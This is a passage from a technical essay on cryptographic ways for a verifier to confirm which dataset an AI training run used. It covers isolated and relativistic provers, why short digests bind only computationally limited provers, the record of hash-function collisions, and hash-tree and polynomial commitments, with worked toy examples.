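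The verifier can also carry information between provers by accident. Crépeau and Yang illustrate this with a deliberately absurd protocol in which the verifier sends a secret string to one prover and passes that prover's reply to the other, who then knows the secret. In real protocols the problem is harder to see. A verifier that chooses its questions to one prover based on the other's answers may help them coordinate, and this can break a commitment even if no complete message gets through. Crépeau and Yang claim that the published soundness proofs did not account for this possibility, not that any existing protocol is unsound. They propose using a separate verifier for each prover and letting the verifiers communicate only at the end. This suits GKR because the verifier can draw its challenges in advance.

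Even with fixed questions, the first prover could signal to the second by delaying its replies, if the delay changes when the second prover receives its question. Babai and colleagues recommend fixing the time, sender and recipient of every message beforehand.

### Distance and the speed of light

Distance can replace walls as a way to keep the provers from communicating before they answer, because no signal travels faster than light. The verifier places an agent with a clock beside each prover. The agents ask their questions at agreed times and reject any answer that arrives late enough for a signal from the other site to have influenced it.

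Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues tested this in *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs* (2020), using a graph of 588 points and 1,097 links. The provers showed that they could colour the points with three colours so that no two linked points match, without revealing the colouring. Any claim with a short written proof can in principle be restated as a colouring problem of this kind. When the sites were 390 metres apart, light needed 1.3 microseconds to travel between them, and the provers answered within 0.84 microseconds. At 60 metres, they took at most 192 of the available 200 nanoseconds. Half a million rounds took about one second at 60 metres and two seconds at 390, and gave a soundness error of e⁻¹⁰⁰.

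That bound covers provers that share ordinary data. Provers could also share entangled quantum particles, which can correlate their answers more strongly than any list of random numbers can, without any communication. Distance does not prevent this because the provers can distribute the particles beforehand. *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security* (Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol designed to withstand it. The probability that entangled provers can change a committed colour is at most slightly more than 1/2, so the verifier needs about twice as many rounds as it would with an ordinary binding commitment. At 300 metres, the 220,000 rounds took 0.22 seconds and used 431 megabytes of random numbers.

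The number of rounds grows with the number of links in the graph. A graph with one link for every bit of a petabyte would need 1.6 × 10¹⁸ rounds, or about 50,000 years at one microsecond each. Clover would need only about 250 rounds, but the replies would take too long to compute. Opposite points on the Earth are 42 milliseconds apart at the speed of light, so the whole conversation would have to finish within that time. With the usual methods, the first prover has to process all 10²⁵ gate values after the first challenge. To do this in 42 milliseconds, it would have to work about 100 million times as fast as the average speed of a sixty-day training run.

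Relativistic commitments can keep a value fixed for longer. In *Experimental bit commitment based on quantum communication and special relativity* (2013), agents in Geneva and Singapore kept a bit committed for 15.6 milliseconds. A protocol with a single round can last at most 21 milliseconds on Earth, according to *24-Hour Relativistic Bit Commitment* (Verbanis, Martin and colleagues, 2016), which used a chain of rounds instead. One prover commits to the bit using a secret random string, the other commits to that string using a second one, and so on, alternating between the sites. Each round has to finish before news of the previous round's question can arrive from the other site. An earlier analysis required the messages to grow exponentially with the number of rounds, but newer proofs showed that the chance of cheating grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. With 128-bit strings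 and five billion rounds, that chance was below one in a billion.

| Commitment to one bit | Distance | Duration | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbanis and colleagues, experiment | 7 km | 24 hours | 162 GB |
| Same sites, projected | 7 km | 1 year | 59 TB |
| Distant sites, projected | 10,000 km | 24 hours | 0.2 GB |
| Distant sites, projected | 10,000 km | 1 year | 81 GB |

Even at 0.2 gigabytes per bit, committing separately to every bit of a petabyte for one day would take 1.6 billion petabytes of data. Committing only to a short encryption key would take far less, but secrecy would again depend on the encryption. The bounds of Verbanis and colleagues cover only provers without entanglement. Weng and colleagues write that relativistic commitments bind more weakly than ordinary ones, so every protocol that uses them needs its own soundness proof.

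### Copies held by rivals

If the provers have opposing interests, the verifier may not need to isolate them. Kol and Raz (2014) adapt GKR to two or more competing cloud companies, and the verifier gets the right answer if at least one company is honest. The verifier still needs the value of the data's extension at one random point.

Rival holders of the dataset could supply that value. If they give the same answer and at least one is honest, the answer is correct. If they disagree, the verifier can trace the dispute to a single word. Suppose one holder of the toy data says that the extension equals 91 at (5, 7) and the other says 29. The verifier asks both for the corresponding value for each half of the data. Both give 86 for the first half, but they give 87 and 94 for the second. Splitting the second half again shows that they disagree about whether the last word is 2 or 3. For a petabyte,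 the search takes 47 steps. The verifier must then look up that one word in a source that both holders accept.

However, the owner has to give a rival the whole dataset, which is what it wants to avoid. The owner could also give out an altered copy from the start, and then even honest holders would agree on the wrong value.

### Two sites under one government

In a treaty between two states, the verifier would naturally question two sites run by the same government. The sites have the same interests, so the verifier cannot rely on rivalry to keep them from colluding. The government also controls the ground between them and can bury a cable years before the inspectors arrive. The inspectors would have to rule out every communication channel in buildings that the other side designed, and a leak of 32 bytes would leave no sign in the answers.

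Timing the answers removes the need to search for cables, but the verifier must keep agents and accurate clocks inside the rival's territory. Weng and colleagues synchronised their clocks with GPS, which the United States operates and whose signals an attacker can fake. Verbanis and colleagues suggest synchronising local clocks in advance with a third clock that travels between the sites. The agents must also keep their questions secret, because if the government copies one agent's list beforehand and sends it to the other site, the distance between the sites no longer offers any protection.

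Alikhani and colleagues mention nuclear warhead verification as a possible use of their method. No proposal from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply isolated provers to verifying AI training. A state that could guard two sites on its rival's territory could probably guard a reading machine there as well, and the machine's fingerprint would tie the proof to the data it had read.

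## Why a short digest binds only a prover with limited computing power

A verifier that is not allowed to read the data and cannot isolate a second prover has to rely on what a single prover sends it. Usually the prover would publish a digest on the day training begins and answer questions about the data later. Whether the digest commits the prover to one set of data depends on how much the prover can compute.

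### Counting the datasets behind one digest

There are 2 to the power (8 × 10¹⁵) possible one-petabyte datasets but only 2²⁵⁶ possible SHA-256 digests, so on average 2 to the power (8 × 10¹⁵ − 256) datasets share each digest. A prover with unlimited computing power can publish the digest of the dataset it trained on, search for another dataset with the same digest, and present the second dataset at the audit. The verifier recomputes the digest and finds that it matches.

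Most of these alternatives are gibberish, but many are readable. Suppose the prover takes a clean dataset and picks 300 sentences, each of which can be worded in two ways. This gives 2³⁰⁰ clean datasets that differ by at most some tens of kilobytes. If the hash function spreads its outputs evenly, about 2⁴⁴ of them have the digest that the prover published.

The same thing happens on a small scale with the toy data (3, 1, 4, 2). Suppose their digest is the value of their extension at the public point (5, 7), which is 91. Another 912,672 datasets, including (38, 1, 4, 75), have the same digest, and anyone can find them with a little algebra. With SHA-256, a huge number of datasets also share each digest, and only the difficulty of finding them protects the verifier.

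### Why a longer conversation does not help

Even if the verifier asks questions before accepting the commitment and keeps some of its random choices secret, a prover that sends fewer bits during the commitment than it would need to describe the data can still switch datasets.

Suppose first that the honest prover uses no randomness and always passes. Once the verifier's random bits are fixed, its messages depend only on what the prover sends, so a prover that sends c bits can produce at most 2ᶜ different conversations. If there are more than 2ᶜ possible datasets, at least two lead to the same conversation, and a prover that holds one of them can later continue as if it had always held the other.

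The verifier's secret coins do not expose the switch. Write τ for the conversation, x for the dataset and ρ for the coins. Each party's messages depend only on its own secrets and on the messages so far, so

Pr[τ | x, ρ] = V(ρ, τ) · P(x, τ)

V is 1 if the coins ρ would have produced the verifier's messages in τ, and 0 otherwise. P is the probability that an honest prover with dataset x would have produced the prover's messages in τ. The conversation rules out some coins and some datasets, but which coins it rules out does not depend on the dataset. Given τ, the coins are therefore independent of which dataset the prover held, so the verifier cannot tell a switch from x to x′ apart from an honest run with x′.

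The argument also covers protocols with random provers and small errors. Suppose an honest prover fails with probability at most ε. A cheating prover does the following:

1. It picks a dataset at random from 2ᵏ candidates and carries out the commitment honestly.
2. It draws a new dataset x′ from those that fit the conversation, giving each candidate a weight of P(x′, τ).
3. It continues honestly with x′.

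The verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − ε, because x′ and the coins have the same joint distribution as in an honest run. The prover might draw its old dataset again, but this happens with probability at most 2^(c−k). To see why, imagine an outsider who tries to guess the prover's dataset without hearing anything. The outsider makes up the prover's c bits, plays the verifier's part and draws x′ as in step 2. The invented bits are all correct with probability 2⁻ᶜ, so the outsider guesses the dataset at least 2⁻ᶜ times as often as step 2 returns it. Nobody can guess one of 2ᵏ equally likely datasets with probability above 2⁻ᵏ, which gives the bound. The prover therefore switches successfully with probability at least

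1 − ε − 2^(c−k)

With a 256-bit digest and the 300 reworded sentences, the last term is 2⁻⁴⁴. If the candidates are all possible petabyte datasets, the term would be only 2 to the power −7.5 × 10¹⁵ even if the prover sent 56 terabytes, the estimated length of a GKR proof of a whole training run.

The argument assumes that everything the verifier knows about the data comes from one conversation with one prover. It does not apply to a secret fingerprint, because the verifier has seen the data. It does not apply to two isolated provers, because the one that opens the commitment did not hear the conversation in which the other made it. It also does not apply to the encrypted archive, because the prover sends as many bits as the data contain.

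A prover with unlimited computing power may still be unable to switch to any dataset it likes, because a protocol can use c bits to fix up to c facts chosen in advance about the data, such as the number of documents. But a digest for a treaty has to fix the answers to questions that nobody has thought of yet, and no short message can do that against such a prover.

### Proving that the prover knows a dataset

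The GKR theorem applies to an input that the verifier can access. Goldwasser and colleagues treat the input as coming from an outside source, possibly the verifier itself. When the verifier holds only a digest, the claim literally becomes that there is some dataset with this digest from which the stated procedure produces these weights.

The claim "some dataset with this digest produces these weights" is nearly always true if the training procedure can produce the weights at all. For a model with a trillion weights, about 2 to the power 7.98 × 10¹⁵ datasets share both the digest and the weights on average. The claim "some dataset with this digest contains nothing from the banned source" is just as likely to be true. A state that trained on banned data could truthfully prove either claim, so its rival would learn almost nothing even from an unconditional proof.

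The prover should therefore have to show that it knows a suitable dataset. Cryptographers define this knowledge using an extractor, an efficient procedure that can run the prover, return it to an earlier state and send it different challenges. A protocol has knowledge soundness if the extractor can obtain a suitable dataset from any prover that convinces the verifier with probability greater than a small threshold q. If the prover succeeds with probability p, the extractor may take time proportional to a polynomial in the length of the data divided by p − q.

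For example, suppose a prover has committed to the toy data and reliably gives correct values of the data's extension. The extractor rewinds the prover four times to the moment after the commitment and asks about a different point each time. Four suitable points give four equations, which the extractor can solve for the four words of data. The verifier never does this in practice because it cannot rewind the prover's computers, but the extractor's existence shows that the prover had the data.

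Knowledge soundness against provers with unlimited computing power, which some protocols have, would not help here. Such a prover could train on banned data and then find a clean dataset with the same digest and final weights, and the extractor would return the clean dataset.

The verifier needs the prover to know no more than one dataset with the published digest. Collision resistance ensures this. *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (Alamgir, Nejati and Bright, 2024) defines it as the infeasibility of finding two different inputs with the same hash. If a prover could convince the verifier about two different datasets under one digest, running the extractor on both proofs would produce a collision. In protocols with short messages, the extractor usually depends on collision resistance too, because it gathers the dataset in pieces over many replays, and a prover that knew a collision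 could give it inconsistent pieces.

### What a collision costs

For an ideal 256-bit hash function, two given datasets have the same digest with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. A list of q datasets contains about q²/2 pairs, so a match becomes likely once q is around 2¹²⁸, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. The world's Bitcoin miners together compute roughly 10²¹ hashes per second, and at that rate computing 2¹²⁸ digests would take about eleven billion years.

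A larger dataset does not make a collision harder to find. SHA-256 processes data in blocks of 64 bytes and carries only 32 bytes from each block to the next. A prover can hash a clean dataset and a banned one almost to the end, then vary the last blocks of each until the results match. Each attempt requires hashing one or two blocks instead of a petabyte. Cryptographers call the result a chosen-prefix collision, because the attacker can choose any data to come before the varied blocks.

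Matching the digest of a fixed dataset is much harder. It takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts in general, and about 2²¹² for a petabyte that SHA-256 processes as one sequence, because the attacker can try to match any of the roughly 2⁴⁴ intermediate results. A prover faces this task if someone else chose the data, or if it committed honestly and decided to cheat later. A prover that plans to cheat from the start can choose both datasets, so the verifier can count on only the 2¹²⁸ attempts.

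The two tasks also rest on different assumptions. Naor and Rothblum describe a memory checker by Blum and colleagues that has its own small memory, which must be reliable but need not be secret. Because the user chose the stored data, the checker's hash function only has to make the harder task infeasible. Such functions exist if one-way functions do. Nobody has derived collision resistance from one-way functions alone, so a digest of the prover's own data needs what appears to be a stronger assumption.

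Quantum computers would reduce these numbers. An algorithm that Brassard, Høyer and Tapp published in 1997 needs only about 2⁸⁵ evaluations, but it has to look up 2⁸⁵ stored hashes in quantum superposition, which take up more than a trillion petabytes at 32 bytes each. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein has argued that anyone who could build so large a machine would find collisions faster with ordinary processors. A 2017 algorithm by Chailloux, Naya-Plasencia and Schrottenloher uses ordinary memory and a small quantum processor, but takes about 2¹⁰² steps, or roughly 200 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

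| Task, for a 256-bit hash function | Ordinary computers | Quantum computers |
|---|---|---|
| Find two datasets with the same digest | 2¹²⁸ | 2⁸⁵ with over a trillion petabytes of quantum-readable memory, or 2¹⁰² with about 80 petabytes of ordinary memory |
| Match the digest of a fixed dataset | 2²⁵⁶, or about 2²¹² for a petabyte under SHA-256 | 2¹²⁸ |

These figures assume that the attacker can do no better than try inputs. Real attacks exploit the structure of a particular hash function.

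### The record of broken hash functions

Collisions in MD5, a 128-bit hash function, have been publicly known since 2004. In 2012, researchers discovered Flame, a spying program on computers in Iran and other Middle Eastern countries that spread by posing as a Windows update. To do this, it needed a certificate that seemed to come from Microsoft, and one of Microsoft's licensing services still signed with MD5. Flame's makers prepared two certificates with the same digest, got the service to sign the harmless one and copied the signature onto the other. Marc Stevens, a cryptographer at the Dutch institute CWI, found that they had used an unpublished kind of chosen-prefix attack. The Washington Post reported that the United States and Israel had developed Flame together.

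SHA-1 lasted longer. Cimpanu's *SHA-1 Collision Attacks are Now Actually Practical and a Looming Danger* dates the theoretical break to 2005 and the first real collision to 2017. CWI and Google produced that collision with about 2⁶³ hash computations, whereas an ideal function with SHA-1's 160-bit output would have required 2⁸⁰. The Hacker News reported that an attacker could use the technique to make two rental agreements with different rents but the same digest. Researchers described a chosen-prefix attack in 2019, and in 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin carried one out in two months on 900 graphics chips.

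Nobody has published a collision for full SHA-256, which scrambles each block in 64 steps. Researchers measure progress by attacking versions with fewer steps. A table in *Practical Collision on SHA-512* (Li, 2025) lists practical collisions for 27 steps in 2011, 28 in 2013 and 31 in 2024. Progress has since sped up. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presented the first practical attack on 35 steps. *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) then reduced the work for 36 steps to 2⁵⁸·¹, less than the SHA-1 collision took. Its attack on 38 steps would take 2¹⁰⁴·³ and does not extend to 39 steps of SHA-256.

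Attacks that match a given digest cover more steps of SHA-256, but are purely theoretical. *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended them from 45 to 47 steps, as part of the first improvement in a decade.

SHA-3 has a different internal design, Keccak, with 24 rounds. Its designers, the Keccak Team, report that the best collision attack reaches six rounds, and they consider even a 12-round version comfortably safe. Researchers are still refining the attacks on five rounds. *Refining Probabilistic-Linearization TIDA for 5-Round SHA3-384 Collision Attacks* (Yan, Bao and Li, 2026) does this for the variant with a 384-bit output.

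| Hash function | Steps or rounds | Practical collisions | Best theoretical collision attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 64 | full function | |
| SHA-1 | 80 | full function | |
| SHA-256 | 64 | 35 steps, with 36 within reach | 38 steps |
| SHA-512 | 80 | 35 steps | 39 steps |
| SHA-3 | 24 | 5 rounds for some variants | 6 rounds |

AI models now find attacks too. In *CryptanalysisBench*, Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) gave five models 191 cryptographic schemes to attack, including 50 unsuccessful candidates for the SHA-3 standard. Each model broke 6 to 12 full-strength schemes of various kinds for which the researchers had found no published practical attack. In November 2026, MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported that an internal model had found practical collisions in two of the SHA-3 candidates, Waterfall-256 and Blender-256. The Waterfall attack takes 0.045 seconds on one processor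 core.

Results against widely used functions are more modest. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports improving attacks on SHA-1 by less than tenfold. Its main results concern HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a version of the AES cipher reduced from 10 rounds to 7. Claude developed the AES attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct.

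On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the schemes, but said that the new post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, were unaffected. Those standards include a signature scheme built from SHA-2 or SHA-3, so the weaknesses are probably not in these hash functions.

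### How long a digest has to bind

A digest has to bind from the moment the prover publishes it until the last audit that opens it, which could be decades later. The attack a prover needs to break the binding depends on when the prover attempts it.

To cheat using a collision, the prover must find a clean dataset and a banned one with the same digest before it publishes that digest. After publication, a new collision doesn't help because it involves a different digest. The prover must instead find another dataset that matches the published digest, which may remain infeasible long after collisions become easy. A laptop can produce MD5 collisions in seconds, but matching a given MD5 digest is still infeasible in practice, even after Guo and colleagues improved the theoretical attack in 2026.

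The main risk is therefore a secret collision attack that the prover already has when it commits. The verifier can limit the time for such an attack by waiting until shortly before the deadline to send a random string that the prover must put in front of the data before hashing. Any collision prepared without the string is then useless. This helps against slow attacks, but not much against a state with many chips. To repeat the two-month SHA-1 computation within a week, an attacker would need about 8,000 graphics chips instead of 900.

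The prover can also publish digests from two unrelated hash functions, such as SHA-256 and SHA-3. To cheat, it would then need two datasets that collide under both functions, so the two digests together are binding as long as either function is. The prover has to apply each function directly to the data. If it applied SHA-3 only to the SHA-256 digest, any two datasets with the same SHA-256 digest would also have the same SHA-3 digest.

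Antoine Joux showed in 2004 that two 256-bit digests together are weaker than one ideal 512-bit digest. An attacker who finds 128 successive collisions in SHA-256, using about 2¹²⁸ operations for each, has two choices at each of 128 places and can combine them into 2¹²⁸ datasets with the same SHA-256 digest. Two of these datasets probably also have the same SHA-3 digest. The whole attack takes about 2¹³⁵ operations, only 128 times as many as for a single function. The second function helps if the first fails completely, because the attacker still needs about 2¹²⁸ operations.

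Adding the second function requires little extra computation. If one core hashes two gigabytes per second with SHA-256 and half a gigabyte per second with SHA-3, computing both digests of a petabyte takes about 700 core-hours.

If a hash function starts to look weak, the parties can renew the digest: the prover publishes a new digest of the same data under a stronger function, and every later audit checks both. Even if the old function fails later, any dataset that passes must match the new digest, so the prover must have had that dataset at the renewal. The old digest was still binding then, so the prover could not have had a different dataset that matched it. The old function therefore only has to remain secure until the renewal.

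If the prover publishes a wrong digest at the renewal, it may go unnoticed until an audit fails years later, and the prover can then blame a clerical error. A guarded machine that recomputes both digests would catch the wrong one immediately, but the verifier would need access to the data.

Renewal depends on some public warning. Users of SHA-1 had twelve years of warning, but moving a large system to new cryptography can also take years. American and British authorities aim to complete the change to quantum-resistant encryption by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own change in the first half of 2027. A treaty could make renewal easier by naming the replacement function in advance and setting regular dates for renewal.

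### Whether this is enough between states

One argument for accepting a digest is that a state has easier ways to cheat than breaking SHA-256, such as bribing an inspector. After more than two decades of public research, even theoretical collision attacks reach only 38 of the hash function's 64 steps. The cryptographer JP Aumasson doubts that AI will change this. Symmetric cryptography includes both ciphers and hash functions, and Aumasson (2026) suggests in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that Anthropic's most significant result may be that its model found no stronger attack on the cipher AES.

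A state with a secret attack on SHA-256 would also have better uses for it than breaking a treaty, since the same function protects software updates and certificates worldwide. If the state did use it to break a treaty and an insider leaked the banned dataset, anyone could hash the banned and permitted datasets and see that their digests match. The match would be hard to explain away and would reveal the attack to everyone.

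Two states could also each name one of the two hash functions. China might ask for SM3, its national standard, and the United States for SHA-3. Each verifier would then need to trust only the function it had named. Pairing SM3 with SHA-3 is better than pairing it with SHA-256, which has a similar structure to SM3.

One objection to relying on a digest is that nobody has proved any hash function collision-resistant. Such a proof would show that P ≠ NP, one of the central open questions in computer science. For SHA-256, a short program that prints a collision must exist because there are more 33-byte strings than digests. Nobody is known to have written it, but that reflects what people know and publish.

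States do not publish every cryptographic attack they know. The makers of the Flame malware had their own attack on MD5, which became public only because someone found the malware. A prover who used such an attack to open a digest falsely would leave no malware to find. The disclosure by Anthropic and OpenAI shows that a government can learn about weaknesses in widely used cryptography before its rivals do. If an AI model found a collision attack on SHA-256, the first government to learn of it could use it on its next commitment.

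A single break also affects every system that uses the broken function and can undo the security of past systems, as Fluri and colleagues note. After an attack was announced, a verifier would not know when its rival had first learned of it, and could no longer be sure of any digest the rival published after that date.

The disagreement is mainly about secret attacks, since the parties can usually deal with public ones through renewal. To cheat, a prover that has to use two unrelated functions and a fresh random string would need secret attacks on both functions that work together within a few days. That seems less likely than tampering with a reading machine or leaking 32 bytes between isolated sites. However, inspectors can search for a tampered machine or a hidden cable, but not for an attack that exists only in a rival's files.

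## Committing to the data with hash trees and polynomial commitments

A verifier would have to rehash an entire petabyte of data to check one document against the data's SHA-256 digest. A hash tree, which Ralph Merkle invented in 1979, lets the verifier check any piece of the data against a 32-byte digest without seeing the rest. GKR's final input check depends on every piece, so it needs a polynomial commitment instead.

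### Building the tree

The prover cuts the petabyte into a billion chunks of one megabyte and hashes each chunk. It then hashes these hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until only one hash remains. The prover publishes this last hash, called the root. Thirty levels of pairing can cover up to 2³⁰ chunks, or about 1.07 billion.

With the toy data (3, 1, 4, 2), the tree has two levels of pairing. To open the third word, the prover sends the 4, the hash of the 2, and the combined hash of the first two words. The verifier hashes the 4, combines that hash with the hash of the 2, combines the result with the hash of the first two words, and compares the final hash with the root. For the petabyte, the prover sends the chunk and one neighbouring hash per level. These 30 hashes, called the opening path, take up 960 bytes.

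If a prover could open the same position to two different chunks, the verifier's calculations would start from different inputs and end at the same root. At some level, two different inputs would then have the same hash, which is a collision. The tree is therefore binding as long as finding a collision in the hash function is infeasible.

Building the tree takes little computation beyond hashing the data. The pairs of hashes total 64 gigabytes, less than a hundredth of a percent of the petabyte, and storing every hash in the tree takes about the same space. If the data are secret, the prover should also append a random string to each chunk before hashing it, because the opening paths reveal the hashes of neighbouring chunks.

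### What spot checks catch

The root commits the prover to the data but gives no information about their quality. To learn more, the verifier opens random chunks and compares them with, for example, a public archive or a list of permitted sources. It must choose the chunks after receiving the root, so that the prover cannot prepare only those.

Suppose the prover says its dataset is an exact copy of a public archive but has altered 1% of the chunks. If the verifier opens 1,000 random chunks, it misses all the altered ones with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. It receives one gigabyte of data and less than a megabyte of opening paths. If the prover has altered only one chunk, the same check finds it with probability one in a million.

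The verifier has to open about 3/f chunks to have a 95% chance of finding an alteration that affects a fraction f of them. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough to backdoor language models could sit in 250 different chunks. The verifier would then have to open 12 million chunks, or 12 terabytes, and would still have to recognise a poisoned document. Chunks of one kilobyte would reduce this to about 3.4 terabytes, more than half of which would be opening paths, but the tree itself would grow from 64 gigabytes to 64 terabytes.

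Sampling is much faster than a full cryptographic proof. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) use it to check the answers of AI models in the cloud, where existing proof systems can take hundreds of seconds per query. The prover records the model's intermediate values in hash trees, and the verifier opens entries along randomly chosen paths through the computation. In tests on an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B, this method cut proving times from minutes to milliseconds.

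### Why a root is not enough for GKR

The verifier cannot do the final input check by opening a few chunks, because the extension's value depends on every word. Suppose the prover has published the root for (3, 1, 4, 2) and claims that the extension equals 29 at (5, 7). The verifier opens the third word and finds the correct value, 4, but it must open all four words to calculate the extension's true value, 91, and reject the claim.

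Using GKR again to prove that the data behind the root have the stated extension value would leave the verifier with another claim of the same kind. The circuit would hash the whole dataset, compare the result with the root and evaluate the extension. Because the circuit's input is the same dataset, this second run would end with a claim about the dataset's extension at a new random point.

A polynomial commitment solves the problem because it lets the prover open a value of the polynomial itself. The procedure is as follows:

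1. The prover commits to the multilinear extension of the data.
2. The parties run GKR on the training claim.
3. The verifier draws its last random challenges, which fix a point r. GKR has now reduced the training claim to the claim that the extension equals v at r.
4. The prover opens the commitment at r, with a proof that the committed polynomial has the value v there.

The prover must commit to its data before it learns the verifier's challenges. Suppose it knows before committing that the challenges will be 5 and 7, and wants the verifier to believe that the squares of its data add up to 50 modulo 97. It sends the constant 25 as its first polynomial, which passes because 25 + 25 = 50. It sends the constant 61 as its second, which passes because 61 + 61 is 25 modulo 97. The extension at (5, 7) must then be a square root of 61, such as 35. The prover therefore commits to (3, 1, 4, 78),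 whose extension equals 35 at that point, and opens the commitment honestly. The verifier accepts, although the squares of these four numbers add up to 96 modulo 97, not 50.

If the prover commits first, it would need to guess the challenges to cheat, and GKR's unconditional bound limits its chance of doing so. Only the opening in step 4 depends on a computational assumption, but that makes the whole protocol an argument rather than a proof. A treaty should also require the commitment before training begins, since a prover that commits afterwards can choose the dataset to suit the inspection.

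A prover that published an ordinary hash root years ago can still use a polynomial commitment. It commits to the extension today and uses GKR to prove that the committed data hash to the old root. The GKR run still ends with a claim about the extension, but the prover can now prove that claim by opening the commitment. A circuit for SHA-256 has tens of thousands of gates for every 64 bytes of data, so hashing the petabyte takes roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ gates. That is less than a ten-millionth of the 10²⁵ gates in the training run.

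### Kilian's argument

The idea of committing to a long string and opening only the parts the verifier asks for goes back to 1992, when Joe Kilian used it to build the first argument much shorter than the evidence behind the claim. Kilian started from probabilistically checkable proofs, which are so redundant that a false claim leaves errors almost everywhere. A verifier who reads a few random places will probably notice one. But the written proof is very long, and the verifier needs to know that the prover isn't making up answers as the questions arrive.

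Kilian's protocol has four messages. The verifier names a collision-resistant hash function. The prover writes out the checkable proof, builds a hash tree over it and sends the root. The verifier sends random coins that determine which places in the proof to read, and the prover reveals those places along with the hashes that link them to the root. These hashes add an overhead that grows only with the logarithm of the proof's length. ZKProof's *Information Theoretic Proof Systems Part II* (2020) describes the same method for proofs that also keep the evidence secret.

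These arguments can be tiny compared with the dataset whose existence they demonstrate. Complexity theorists have good reasons to believe that proofs with unconditional soundness cannot, in general, be this short for such claims.

The extractor recovers the committed string by rewinding the prover. This is harder with a quantum prover, because measuring the prover's answer can disturb its internal state. *Quantum Rewinding for IOP-Based Succinct Arguments* (2024) addresses this difficulty for modern descendants of Kilian's protocol, in which the prover sends several long messages and commits to each with a hash tree. Researchers had proved these protocols secure against ordinary computers only shortly before.

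To apply Kilian's protocol directly to training, the prover would have to write a checkable proof at least as long as the record of all 10²⁵ operations. With GKR, the prover commits only to the inputs. *The Sum-Check Protocol over Fields of Small Characteristic* (Bagad, Domb and Thaler, 2024) names this as a main advantage of sum-check, because committing to long lists of numbers is a bottleneck for provers in time and memory.

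### Hash-based polynomial commitments

Ligero, a scheme from 2017, shows how to use a hash tree to open a polynomial. The prover writes the data as a table and lengthens each row with a Reed–Solomon code, an error-correcting code that treats the row's numbers as values of a polynomial and adds the polynomial's values at further points. The prover then hashes each column of the longer table and builds a hash tree over these hashes.

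The toy data form two rows, (3, 1) and (4, 2). Two points determine a line, so the rows become the lines 3 − 2X and 4 − 2X. The prover writes down their values at X = 0, 1, …, 7 in a table with two rows and eight columns.

To evaluate the extension at (5, 7), the prover multiplies the first row by 1 − 5 = −4 and the second by 5, adds them and sends the result, (8, 6). The verifier multiplies these two numbers by 1 − 7 = −6 and 7 and adds the products to get −48 + 42 = −6, or 91 modulo 97. It then checks the combined row against the commitment. The row (8, 6) corresponds to the line 8 − 2X, which equals 2 at X = 3. The verifier opens column 3 of the table, which contains −3 and −2, and confirms that (−4)(−3) + 5(−2) is also 2.

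A lying prover that needs the value 29 could send (8, 11) instead, because −48 + 77 = 29. But this row corresponds to the line 8 + 3X, which meets the true line 8 − 2X only at X = 0, so checking one random column exposes the lie with probability 7/8. Without the code, the false row would differ from the true one in only one of two places, and a random check of a longer row could easily miss a single wrong number.

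The prover might also have filled the table with rows that are not codewords. To rule this out, the verifier asks for another combination of the rows with random weights and checks it against the same columns.

If encoding doubles the length of each row, the verifier must open about 300 columns to bring the soundness error of these checks down to 2⁻¹²⁸. For a petabyte of data, the shortest proof is then about six gigabytes and comes from a table with about 1.3 million rows and 97 million columns before encoding. An opened column reveals encoded data, or raw data in the case of the first two columns in the example, so a prover that wants secrecy has to mix in random numbers.

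Folding makes the proof much shorter. FRI, published in 2018, introduced this method for polynomials in one variable, and BaseFold and WHIR use it for multilinear ones. The prover folds the encoded data in half, much as in the proofs of proximity, commits to the result with a new hash tree, and repeats until only a few numbers remain. The verifier opens matching positions in successive trees to check that the prover folded correctly. A petabyte needs about 47 folds, and with 300 positions per tree the opening paths add up to about 11 megabytes. Practical versions reduce this total by folding several times between commitments.

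Other schemes replace the Reed–Solomon code with one that is faster to compute. In an online catalogue of multilinear commitments, alinush lists Bolt (2026) as needing only about three additions per word to encode the data, plus the hashing. alinush warns that an AI model filled in most of the catalogue's tables and that some entries may be wrong. These faster codes usually leave less distance between codewords, so the verifier has to open more positions. The catalogue gives a distance of about 4% for the code in Brakedown, an earlier scheme. By the same calculation as for Ligero, that would mean opening about 4,400 columns instead of 300.

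### Commitments from groups and lattices

In a hash-based scheme, the verifier has to test whether the prover combined the rows correctly. Some other commitments let the verifier combine the rows itself, without seeing the data. Hyrax, from 2018, uses a group in which discrete logarithms are hard to compute, meaning that anyone can raise an element g to the power a, but nobody knows a fast way to find a from the result. The prover commits to a row (a, b) by publishing gᵃhᵇ, where g and h are public elements that nobody knows how to express as powers of each other.

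Multiplying two such commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the rows. In the toy example, the verifier raises the commitment for (3, 1) to the power −4 and the commitment for (4, 2) to the power 5, then multiplies the results to get a commitment to (8, 6). The prover then only has to show that the entries of this row, weighted by −6 and 7, sum to −6. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a prime of about 256 bits, not 97. A prover that could open gᵃhᵇ to two different rows could calculate the discrete logarithm of h. If the prover adds a random factor to each commitment, the data stay secret even from a verifier with unlimited computing power.

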